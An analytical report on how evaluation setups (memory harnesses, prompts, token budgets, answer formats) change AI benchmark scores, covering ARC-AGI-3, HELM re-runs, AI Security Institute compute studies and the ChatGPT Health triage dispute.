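OpenAI's finding changes how one should read *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize had published in May. The foundation's staff reviewed 160 recordings with the help of AI tools and attributed the failures to the models. The models noticed what a key did but didn't turn it into a plan, mistook the games for Tetris or Breakout, and beat a level without learning from it. GPT-5.5 would name the right idea and then reconsider it, switching from Tetris to Frogger to Pong. One would expect much the same behavior from a player whose reasoning was lost after every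 move.

However, the match is loose. GPT-5.5 had not returned its reasoning in the normal test, so the staff studied it in a separate mode, where they asked it to describe its thinking more explicitly. Forgetting also explains little of Claude Opus 4.7's behaviour. In one game it formed a wrong theory of what a click did and passed the first level by luck. It kept the theory through the second level, and a better memory might only have made it more confident that the theory was right.

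### Which settings count as fair

ARC Prize answered that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison between companies fair. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the dispute then became whether the comparison was fair. The foundation may have tested Sol through an older type of interface, an "OpenAI-style completions API", which lacked features that Anthropic's interface for Claude already offered. If so, the same harness gave Anthropic's models an advantage over OpenAI's. The Decoder did not settle the question, but OpenAI advises developers to use the Responses API and avoid the older Chat Completions API, which suggests that the choice matters for its models.

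Chollet's reply was conciliatory. He ruled out any harness made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general-purpose settings that are available to every API user and that nobody had developed for ARC-AGI-3. Retained reasoning and compaction meet those conditions, and The Decoder reasonably read this as a concession that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. Chollet acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if each company uses different settings, but thought this acceptable as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

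The claim in The Decoder's headline is less well supported than OpenAI's diagnosis. Sol's 38.3% and the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had just scored don't show which model would win on the same games with comparable settings. Opus 5's result is an official score from the semi-private games, while Sol's comes from the public ones. With the official harness, Sol had scored 1.7 times as much on the public games as on the semi-private ones.

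It is unclear which set ARC Prize considers harder. The launch paper describes the public games as easier for both people and AI, but ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*, as it stood in November 2026, describes them as harder. Sol's two scores are consistent with the paper.

Harnesses made specifically for these games cross Chollet's line. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe one, called Schema, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. It has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% with Schema, compared with 13.3% on the same 25 games with the official harness and 38.3% with two general settings. The Schema score is somewhat inflated, because Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80 with more reasoning effort and kept the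 better result. Even so, Sol was capable of most of what the public games require once the harness gave it a method for playing them.

In a related competition that ARC Prize ran in 2026, entrants had to work offline on limited hardware. Frieder's (2026) entry, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, ran a model with freely available weights on a single graphics card. The system wrote confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files, which it could still read after the earlier conversation was no longer available. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, well above Sol's score with retained reasoning and compaction, though the games differed. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices together, so the files alone do not explain it.

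### GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and ARC Prize tested it in two ways. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a minimal setup, called the Standard harness, and the Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and uses compaction, much as OpenAI had done in July. This time ARC Prize ran both itself, on the semi-private games. The "reasoning effort" setting controls how much the model thinks before it replies.

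| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness (nearest $1,000) | Cost, Provider Adapter (nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

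The amount of reasoning changed the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. At low reasoning effort, the same model scored 17.5% or 98.0%, depending on what it could remember between moves.

At the bottom of the Standard column, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize does not explain why. With no private reasoning, the model may do its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, some of that thinking would move into private reasoning, which the harness discards. If so, Astra did worse at low effort because it lost that reasoning between moves, which would further support OpenAI's diagnosis. Comparing the length and content of the notes at the two settings could test this explanation.

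Differences of about a point within the Provider Adapter column mean little. ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, and across 55 games, the gap between 98.6% and 99.9% amounts to less than one game. The gap between the two harnesses is far too large and consistent to be chance.

The better results also cost less. At maximum effort, Astra cost about $315 a game with the Provider Adapter and $475 with the Standard harness. On the tasks that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter. For comparison, ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they finished it. Every run in the table exceeded the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy, so applying the policy strictly would have ruled out both of the famous scores.

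Comparing Astra with earlier models depends on whether the Standard harness has changed since Sol used it in July. ARC Prize announced no change. In September it described the harness as letting a model "carry forward notes it chooses to keep", which sounds more generous than OpenAI's account of reasoning discarded and history cut off. But the March prompt had already stated that the model's whole reply would be carried forward, and OpenAI had noted that Sol could see its earlier notes. The two descriptions probably refer to the same arrangement, with ARC Prize emphasizing what the model keeps and OpenAI what it loses. It is unclear from the September post whether notes from early in a game now survive the 175,000-character limit. If they do, Astra had a somewhat easier test than Sol.

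If the harness stayed the same, the fair comparison between Astra and Sol is 62.7% against 7.8%. Much of the press, including the technology site TNW by its own admission, instead compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which credits the new model with the effect of the new harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects the comparison, but its title gives the harness too much credit. Sol had also played with retained reasoning and compaction, and it scored 38.3%, though on different games. With the same kind of help, Astra scored 99.9%, so the model must have contributed a great deal.

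### What each harness measures

ARC Prize argues, under the heading "Two Harnesses, Two Questions", that both scores are worth having. The Standard harness compares models through one minimal interface that favours no provider. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its own company designed for it. ARC Prize promised to publish both scores with labels, but it still believes that a future AGI (an AI that can learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently) should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

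This argument has some merit, since a generally intelligent player that knows only its written replies will be kept should write down what it needs. Astra partly did so, inventing a compact shorthand to record where objects were, which controls moved them and what remained of its plan. One note described the player as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west". ARC Prize had seen other models take notes, but Astra's were more precise and held more information.

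A low score with the Standard harness can therefore mean that the model is bad at learning the game, or that it learns well but leaves poor notes for the next turn. The prompt makes the second failure more likely because it states that the reply will be carried forward but omits that the private reasoning will be discarded.

The human testers had no scratch pad, but they could remember on one move what they had thought on the last. ARC Prize states in its policy that it tries to give every test-taker, human or AI, the same procedure. The Provider Adapter comes closer to that standard, so it is the better basis for comparing a model's actions with a person's. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

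OpenAI argues that tests should reflect how people use its models. The models learn during training to reason privately and to build on that reasoning later, and OpenAI's products let them do so. A test that removes the reasoning measures the model in a state that no ChatGPT or Codex user encounters. OpenAI therefore recommends that people comparing models rely on tests with production settings. This is the right advice for a company choosing an AI agent, but it also benefits OpenAI by raising its scores and bringing more users to its newer interface. Production settings also mean that a comparison between two companies' models partly measures their memory software, which either company can change without changing its model.

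ARC Prize's launch paper contains the best argument for counting that software as part of the system. In it, ARC Prize says the official leaderboard should cover general systems that a company serves through a general-purpose API, and expects the best ideas from outside harnesses to end up inside such systems. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its working. Outside researchers first added this to GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into o1, its first reasoning model. Retained reasoning and compaction have moved in the same direction. Once a provider offers them to every customer, leaving them out of the test setup needs as much justification as including them.

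Sol learned a good deal more once it could keep its reasoning, so its earlier score of 7.8% did not establish that it was unable to learn unfamiliar games. Even with the two settings, however, Sol scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester and far below what Astra would score two months later. The scores below 1% at launch show that the models of March 2026 learned almost nothing from these games with no tools and with ARC Prize's way of managing their memory. That is a narrower claim than the one ARC Prize drew from those scores about the gap between AI and people. How much the models would have gained from better memory is unknown, except that Opus 4.6 went from zero to nearly full marks on one game with the harness from Duke.

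### Newer models

Results since September have made the choice of harness more important for ranking the best models. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that runs to 20 November 2026, lists scores of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 97.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 97.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. It gives one score per model and does not name the harness, despite the promise of clear labels.

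Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports some of the missing figures. With the Standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 leads at 81.2%, while GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% and Gemini 4 Argon 49.8%. The top models are almost level when they use their own companies' memory features, but more than 30 points apart when they must rely on their notes. The Standard harness is now the more useful test for distinguishing between them, whatever one thinks of it as a measure of intelligence, but the Provider Adapter scores already show whether they can learn an unfamiliar game of this kind.

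The missing labels matter more at the lower end of the table. ARC Prize lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8% and the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.8%, both below Sol's score in July. If these scores come from the Standard harness, the models may have failed to learn the games, or they may have learned something on each move and lost it before the next. A second run with reasoning retained would help show which happened.

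## Re-running standard benchmarks with different prompts and larger compute budgets

ARC-AGI-3 is an unusual test, so the 36-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores at maximum effort may not be typical. Most benchmarks consist of separate questions or programming tasks. Researchers can measure how much the setup affects scores on these benchmarks by rerunning the same models on the same tasks and changing only the prompt or the token budget.

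### How much a better prompt adds

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is a widely used suite of benchmarks with public leaderboards. The leaderboards typically test every model with one fixed prompt. For *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), Aali, Mohsin and colleagues at Stanford re-ran seven of the benchmarks with five different prompts. Three of the seven cover general reasoning, graduate-level science and school mathematics, and the other four are medical. They tested six models, dating from May 2024 to August 2025.

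The first prompt was HELM's usual instruction to answer without any working. The second put the same instruction into the template of DSPy, a program for building and testing prompts. The third added an instruction to reason step by step before answering.

Software wrote the last two prompts without using the test questions. One optimiser ran the model on practice questions and collected the ones the model answered correctly. It then tested random sets of up to three of these as worked examples and kept the set that did best on another batch of practice questions. The other optimiser also used a language model to propose new instructions, and searched for the best combination of instruction and examples.

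Average accuracy across all models and benchmarks was 60.5% with HELM's prompt and 61.4% with DSPy's template. Step-by-step reasoning raised it to 66.2%, and the optimisers added another 0.1 percentage points. With each model's best prompt, average accuracy was about 6 points higher than with HELM's prompt.

Most of the gain therefore came from letting the models write out their working. The effect was largest on tasks that required calculation. On MedCalc-Bench, where models calculate a clinical value from a patient's notes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 21.0% to 35.3% when it was asked to reason step by step. Aali and colleagues also tested models with and without the step-by-step request while keeping the instructions and examples the same. Qwen3 4B, a small model from Alibaba, averaged 8.7% on MedCalc-Bench without the request and 21.7% with it.

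Automatic prompt optimisation occasionally lowered scores. On one reasoning benchmark, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 64.7% with HELM's prompt, 68.5% with the step-by-step prompt and 56.5% with the prompt from the more elaborate optimiser. That optimiser is meant to have at least 200 practice questions, but here it had 70.

HELM deliberately uses simple prompts to encourage developers to build models that work without "model-specific incantations". This aim is sensible, but a short request to reason step by step is the same for every model, so HELM could include it and still treat all models alike.

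The order of the models changed on five of the seven benchmarks when each model was given its best prompt. Some of these changes are too small to mean much. On MedCalc-Bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 13 points behind OpenAI's o3-mini to 0.6 points ahead, which is a tie, but closing a 13-point gap is still important. The change in school mathematics is clearer. GPT-4o went from 3 points behind Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to more than 6 points ahead. Choosing each model's best prompt by its score on the test questions slightly inflates all the results, but the step-by-step prompt alone accounts for nearly all of the average gain.

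Qwen3 4B gained the most, rising from 47.8% to 60.4%. With its best prompt, it outscored Llama 3.3 70B, a model about 18 times its size, which scored 57.2% with HELM's prompt. That comparison is unfair because Llama also improves with a better prompt. Anyone who compares a developer's self-reported score with a leaderboard score may be making the same mistake.

### Elaborate prompts and newer models

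The only reasoning model in the Stanford study, o3-mini, gained the least, at 2.3 points. Asking it to reason step by step did not raise its score beyond what it achieved with the template, presumably because it already writes out its reasoning.

*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) argues that an elaborate prompt can help one model but hurt its successor's performance. Khan, an independent researcher, gave OpenAI's models school mathematics problems as bare questions, with a request to think step by step, and with a list of rules. The rules told the model to act as "a pure mathematical reasoning engine" and forbade it to use common sense. GPT-4o solved 93 of 100 problems with the step-by-step request and 97 with the rules. On 1,317 problems, GPT-5 scored 96.36% with the step-by-step request but only 94.00% with the rules, the same as with the bare questions.

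Khan argues that the rules kept GPT-4o from adding its own assumptions but made GPT-5 read ordinary English too literally. In one problem, Ben's phone is "two times older" than a phone that is one year old. The answer key gives the age of Ben's phone as two years. With the rules, GPT-5 added two times one year to the original year and got three.

The result for GPT-4o is weak. Even if the two prompts gave different results on only four problems, all four would favour the same prompt by chance one time in eight. Khan also describes the rules as rescuing a problem that GPT-4o got right without them. The GPT-5 result rests on a difference of 31 problems, which is hard to attribute to chance. But Khan's model label is dated October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5, so it is unclear which model produced the result.

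In *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?*, a study of the words "this" and "that", Wang, Chersoni and Huang (2026) tried five styles of prompt on five models from 2025, in English and Chinese. In a typical question, Ava and Irie are at opposite ends of a table with three plates of fruit. Ava says "Eat that plate of fruit", and the model must say which plates are left. They found that the differences between prompts were small and inconsistent, and used a single style from then on.

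This pilot test had 20 questions, no agreed right answers and no older models, so it can't show that prompting matters less than it used to. The differences also weren't always small. GPT-5.1 answered "all of the above" in 43% to 68% of its English answers, depending on the prompt, while people almost never give that answer to these questions.

There is little evidence that prompting skill in general is losing its value. The evidence is more convincing for prompts that ask a model to reason step by step, since a reasoning model does this anyway. The tester still decides how much reasoning the model may write.

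### Scores at larger token budgets

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured what happens when models are allowed to write far more. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested three generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of OpenAI's models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. It also included earlier results from two hacking tests, one covering ten models and the other five.

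The re-runs used one simple harness throughout and changed the usual setup in three ways. The token budget was larger, in most cases by a factor of ten or more over common defaults. Compaction was turned on for conversations longer than 130,000 tokens. The model could also submit up to 999 answers to the same task, but was stopped when it kept repeating itself. In half of the runs on the five main benchmarks, the model was told after each submission whether it was right, and in the other half it was told only that its answer had been saved.

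For most of the benchmarks, the score at a given budget is the share of runs that had produced a correct answer within that many tokens. HealthBench gives partial credit, so its score is based on the best answer up to that point. The table shows how much the average score rose from the top of the usual budget range to the largest budget in the study.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget, in tokens | Gain, in points |
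|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Jobs at a computer's command line | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

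The two large gains varied widely from model to model, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The gains on the two programming benchmarks were small partly because their usual budgets are already large. A tester whose budget was at the lower end of the usual range could miss a larger gain than the table shows.

McFadyen and colleagues treat a score as having levelled off if it grows by less than 1 point for each tenfold increase in the budget, or 0.3 points for the last doubling. By this standard, all six models levelled off on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens. On TerminalBench, all six were still improving at 10 million tokens. The paper lists this among the substantial improvements, but a gain of 1.3 points hardly justifies that. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier than their successors. On Humanity's Last Exam without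 feedback, five of the six levelled off between 64,000 and 5 million tokens.

A flat curve can mean that a model has reached the limit of its ability or that it has little of the task left to complete. On The Last Ones, one of the hacking tests, which simulates a 32-step attack, two of the five models levelled off with a budget of 100 million tokens. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seems to have reached that limit, while the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had already completed most of the steps.

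Whether a curve is flat also depends on how the token budget is divided. On HealthBench, a single long run soon stopped improving. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same budget among ten separate runs and counted only the best one, the share of answers scoring above the median rose from 50% to 78%. On Humanity's Last Exam the same change raised the score from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath it added only 3 points, probably because those problems need long, uninterrupted work.

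Some of the improvement comes from extra guesses. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget raised scores by 15.5 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and by 8.3 points without that feedback. Models typically needed a dozen submissions to get most of the benefit. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one.

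McFadyen and colleagues call their results a "conservative lower bound" because they used a plain harness not tailored to any benchmark. A more elaborate search, or a harness built for the task, might raise the scores further. The term is fair if the question is whether the models can produce a right answer at some point. But the scores are too optimistic for a user who can't recognise the right answer, because one success in twelve attempts earns full credit.

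### Under-elicitation in risk tests

Someone using a model to break into a computer can usually tell whether an attempt has worked, discard the failures and pay for more attempts. Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds is therefore about right for a test of hacking, though it would be too generous for a test of medical advice.

The second hacking test consists of 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so a smaller budget would have understated what they could do, and even this one was too small to show their limit.

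Under-elicitation matters more in tests for dangerous capabilities than in most tests, because a low score is taken as a sign of safety. Suppose a company has promised stricter safeguards for any model that solves half of a set of hacking tasks. Its new model solves 40% with 1 million tokens and gains 8 percentage points with every tenfold increase, so it would solve 48% with 10 million and 56% with 100 million. An evaluator who stopped at 1 million would report a score 10 points below the threshold, and the company would release the model without the promised safeguards. The score may not keep rising at the same rate beyond the tested budgets, but if it is still rising at the largest one, the evaluator cannot conclude that the model falls short of the threshold.

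Keeping the budget fixed from year to year makes this worse. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if a model succeeded in at least two of five attempts. Newer models solved more tasks on every benchmark they analysed, and on the hacking tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench the improvement was concentrated in the harder tasks. Newer models also tended to make better use of large budgets, so a budget that was enough to show what last year's model could do may be too small for this year's. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve and comparing generations at the same budgets over a wide range. The lower end of the curve is also useful because it shows what someone with little money could do.

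An evaluator who is determined to find a dangerous ability can make the opposite error and keep adding help until the model succeeds. The result may then reflect the help rather than the model's ability.

### When help supplies the answer

*STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) shows how far help can raise a model's score without proving that the model has the ability being tested. The IBM team gave six small models mathematics problems and problems about dates and times. When a model failed a problem, the team gave it the first step of a larger model's solution, then the first two, and so on, but never the last step.

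One problem asks how much Janet earns each day by selling eggs. To solve it, a model has to add up the eggs she uses, subtract that total from the eggs she has, and multiply the remainder by the price. One model failed the original problem and failed again when it was told how many eggs she used. It gave the correct answer of $18 when it was told how many eggs she had left to sell, but then it only had to multiply that number by the price.

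Scores rose on all three benchmarks, but An and colleagues say this does not reflect improved capability. They use the method to find where a model's reasoning breaks down. On one group of time problems, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B solved 67% unaided and all of the rest with help. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B still failed 59% of them when only the last step was left.

In a further experiment, An and colleagues took problems that the models had solved when given intermediate answers, and replaced those answers with uninformative text. Accuracy fell from 100% to about 12%. The models' success had therefore depended mostly on the intermediate answers, and finding those was part of the original problem.

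A useful criterion for judging help given to a model is whether the tester could have provided it without knowing the answer to the particular question. A request to reason step by step, a larger token budget and worked examples from other questions all meet this criterion. IBM's solved steps don't meet it. Telling a model whether its answer is right doesn't either, unless the user would find that out anyway, as a programmer does by running the code. With four answer options and unlimited attempts, such feedback would guarantee full marks to a model that knew nothing but never repeated a wrong guess. McFadyen and colleagues left multiple-choice questions out of their version of Humanity's Last Exam.

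The condition is not enough on its own, because general help can also do part of the task for the model. When Apple's researchers supplied the standard method for solving the Tower of Hanoi, they did not reveal any particular solution, but the test no longer measured whether a model could find the method. A tester can reasonably supply a method to study how well a model carries it out, as long as they disclose this when reporting the score.

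### A small diagnosis

*அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B* (Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane, 2026) shows how to use this kind of help to decide what to fix. The researchers trained a small Tamil language model from scratch for about $13,900, including the cost of an earlier version. In an informal comparison, the model failed every problem that needed several steps of reasoning. Before considering further training, they checked whether a different prompt would be enough.

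One study tested a model on 40 original problems, each with one checkable answer, using three prompts: a request for a direct answer, a request to think step by step, and three worked examples. The model solved 14 problems when it answered directly and 17 with the worked examples. This gain of 3 problems fell short of the 6-problem minimum set in advance.

Results differed sharply by type of problem, which the total does not show. With worked examples, the model solved 11 of the 12 arithmetic problems, up from 3, but did not improve on the logic, ordering and sequence problems. Subtracting the arithmetic results from the totals shows that correct answers on the other 28 problems fell from 11 to 6.

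The arithmetic gain is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance, even with 12 problems, though Kumaresan and colleagues had not planned to judge the result by this breakdown. The same three examples came before every problem, so they could not have supplied the answers to individual problems. The model could evidently do most of this arithmetic, but the request for a direct answer had hidden this ability. Requiring a single-letter answer, as in the dispute over ChatGPT Health, could have a similar effect.

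The result is less clear for the logic and ordering problems. The drop from 11 to 6 could be chance, or the arithmetic examples may have led the model to treat these problems as arithmetic too. Three prompts are also too few to establish that a model can't reason about logic or order. But the easiest remedy failed, so a lack of ability is now more likely. Kumaresan and colleagues could recommend worked examples to users who need arithmetic now, and test examples written for logic and ordering before they pay for more training.

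## ChatGPT Health and missed emergencies: the effect of the answer format

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a ChatGPT feature that answers health questions and can draw on a user's medical records. Two days later, researchers at the Mount Sinai hospital system in New York began testing whether it would tell people with medical emergencies to go to hospital. They reported in February that 52% of its replies to emergency cases recommended less urgent care. OpenAI replied that the test did not resemble normal use. A group at Macquarie University in Sydney blamed the answer format, which made ChatGPT Health pick one of four letters.

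### Sixty cases in sixteen versions

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) used four levels: A for staying at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now. Under-triage means recommending a less urgent level than the patient needs.

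The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios and made two cases from each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood tests. They then produced 16 versions of each case by changing the patient's race and gender, adding or omitting a remark by family or friends playing down the symptoms, and adding or omitting an obstacle to getting care. They sent each of the resulting 960 messages in a new conversation. Three doctors used medical guidelines to set the right level for each case. Half of the cases had one right answer, and the other half were borderline, with two neighbouring levels accepted.

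The messages were organized under labels such as "Symptoms" and "History". ChatGPT Health was told to reply with an explanation of up to 150 words, one letter, and a confidence rating. It was also told to use only the information in the message, and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first.

### Where the 52% comes from

Only four of the cases with one right answer were emergencies. They came from two scenarios, one about an asthma attack and the other about diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. Each case had 16 versions, which gave 64 replies. Ramaswamy and colleagues counted 33 that were not urgent enough, all with the answer C.

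| Emergency | Under-triage, symptoms only | Under-triage, with measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| DKA | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |

The headline figure is therefore the average of 88% for asthma and 16% for DKA, and a different mix of emergencies would have given a different figure. After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook ones: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health chose D in all 128 replies to these. Across all six scenarios, under-triage falls to 17%.

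Ramaswamy and colleagues distinguish the two groups, arguing that ChatGPT Health recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger comes from how an illness is likely to progress. The replies fit this explanation, but two scenarios are too few to establish it. The extra tests also took place on 27 January, more than two weeks after the main ones, and OpenAI may have changed the product in between.

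The 64 replies provide less information than replies to 64 separate cases would, because all 16 versions of a case share the same medical facts. A peer reviewer objected that the variations had barely affected the results, so the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times". The reviewer also thought ChatGPT Health handled emergencies better than the paper had first suggested.

The individual errors still look serious. The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the case with measurements, the patient's blood contained slightly too much carbon dioxide. ChatGPT Health called this an early sign of worsening breathing but advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In some replies about DKA, it correctly named the condition but still chose C.

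### Reassuring relatives and a missing banner

The remarks by family and friends had an effect only in borderline cases, where ChatGPT Health changed its answer from the one it gave to the plain version of the case in 13.3% of replies with such a remark and 3.3% of those without. Mount Sinai emphasised that most of the changes were towards less urgent care, but the count was only 21 out of 40. There is little sign that the remarks made the advice dangerous, since only 3 of the 480 borderline replies fell below the lowest acceptable level.

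The study also tested a safeguard, a banner with a crisis line that ChatGPT is supposed to show when a user mentions suicidal thoughts. The banner appeared in only 4 of 14 such cases. In one scenario, it appeared every time the message contained no test results, but never when the message included normal results. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the study's senior author, Girish Nadkarni, called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk".

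The counts are stronger evidence that the banner appeared inconsistently than that it appeared less often for patients at higher risk. It appeared in 16 of 96 replies to patients who had mentioned a suicide method, and in 23 of 96 replies to patients who had active suicidal thoughts but had not mentioned a method. Each total comes from a single scenario. Because the banner is part of the product rather than the model, a test of the model alone would have missed the fault.

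### Objections before and after publication

The peer reviewers had already raised most of the later objections. One found the messages unlike anything a real patient would write, and suggested letting ChatGPT Health answer freely and sorting the answers into levels afterwards. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they had chosen the letter format because it makes results reproducible and leaves less to interpretation. They acknowledged in the paper that open-ended answers might be more hedged, but they had not tried any other wording.

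Another reviewer pointed out that people in a true emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than consult a chatbot. Ramaswamy and colleagues answered that the tool is available at all hours and that OpenAI's own HealthBench includes emergency referrals.

They also argued that real-world error rates are probably higher than the rates they found, because patients give less complete information than the study's test messages did. In their letter to the reviewers they were more cautious, writing that only a direct test could show whether real-world rates are higher or lower. The letter's position is more convincing, since a real patient may leave out facts but can also supply them when asked.

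OpenAI's defence relied on this point. A spokesperson, Brianna Bower, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026), the company said it had built the product for conversations in which users answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people had access while it worked on safety. These statements give a reason to doubt the 52% figure, but they include no results from such conversations. Nadkarni answered that people will use the tool for triage whatever its intended purpose.

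### Three models that failed only when they had to pick a letter

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) argue most strongly against the Mount Sinai test in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*. ChatGPT Health was not available in their region, so the Macquarie group tested five general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In what they now call Study 1, they gave each model the same facts about an asthma attack 50 times, requiring it to answer with a letter in 25 runs and letting it answer in free text in the other 25. The table shows how often each model recommended emergency care.

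| Model | Forced letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Chance cannot explain the results in the first three rows. Those models could recognise this emergency, and the letter format hid that ability. But this was a single case, which the group had written with the help of language models, and it was not Mount Sinai's asthma case.

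Across all 17 scenarios in Study 1, accuracy was 63.6% with exam-style prompts and 70.1% with patient-style messages and free-text answers. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the answer format, because the researchers also removed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message.

They also objected to Mount Sinai's instruction to use only the information in the message, because they thought it "disables the model's training knowledge". That is an overstatement, since a model needs its medical knowledge to interpret the symptoms at all, and the instruction had no consistent effect when the group tested it separately.

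In Study 1, removing the forced letter made the measured result worse on the case that had caused most of the trouble, which is a reason for caution about the study's title. The group took Mount Sinai's original asthma message without measurements, removed the instructions around it, and gave it to each of the five models twice. Nine of the ten free-text replies were graded one level below emergency. When the models had to answer the original message with a letter, two of the five had recommended emergency care.

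### The original cases in four formats

A later version of the paper adds Study 2, which used the plain version of all 60 Mount Sinai cases. The group rewrote each message in a patient's words, and a doctor checked that the rewrites kept the facts. The group then tested six models with both wordings and both answer formats.

| Wording | Answer | Correct, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
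|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter and explanation (exact prompt) | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

With the original wording, the answer format made no clear difference to overall accuracy. With the patient's wording, models were more accurate when they had to answer with a letter than when they answered in free text. The letter was right in 68 of the 90 pairs of answers where only one format was right. The group's significance tests don't account for the same cases recurring for every model, so they make this result look more certain than it is. The result still contradicts the idea that free text generally produces better triage.

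Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew the general claim that natural interaction "rescues" triage, and narrowed the paper's title and conclusions. They concede that their design shows that the scores depend on the format, but not that the format caused the failures.

### How same-day advice became a missed emergency

The 50% in the last row of the table came about differently from Mount Sinai's 52%, so the similarity does not necessarily confirm Mount Sinai's result. In the free-text conditions, two language models assigned each reply to one of the four levels. Every reply they graded below emergency received a C, the level for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

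The replies were more urgent than that. For the DKA case without measurements, the models typically wrote that this looked like DKA and that the patient should check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or could not be taken. For the asthma case without measurements, they advised being seen within hours at an urgent care clinic or an emergency department.

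Mount Sinai's scale has no level for "today", so this advice falls between C and D. The judges were told to grade the main recommendation and ignore its conditions, and they mostly rounded down to C. When the models had to choose a letter for the same DKA message, they rounded up to D in all 12 replies.

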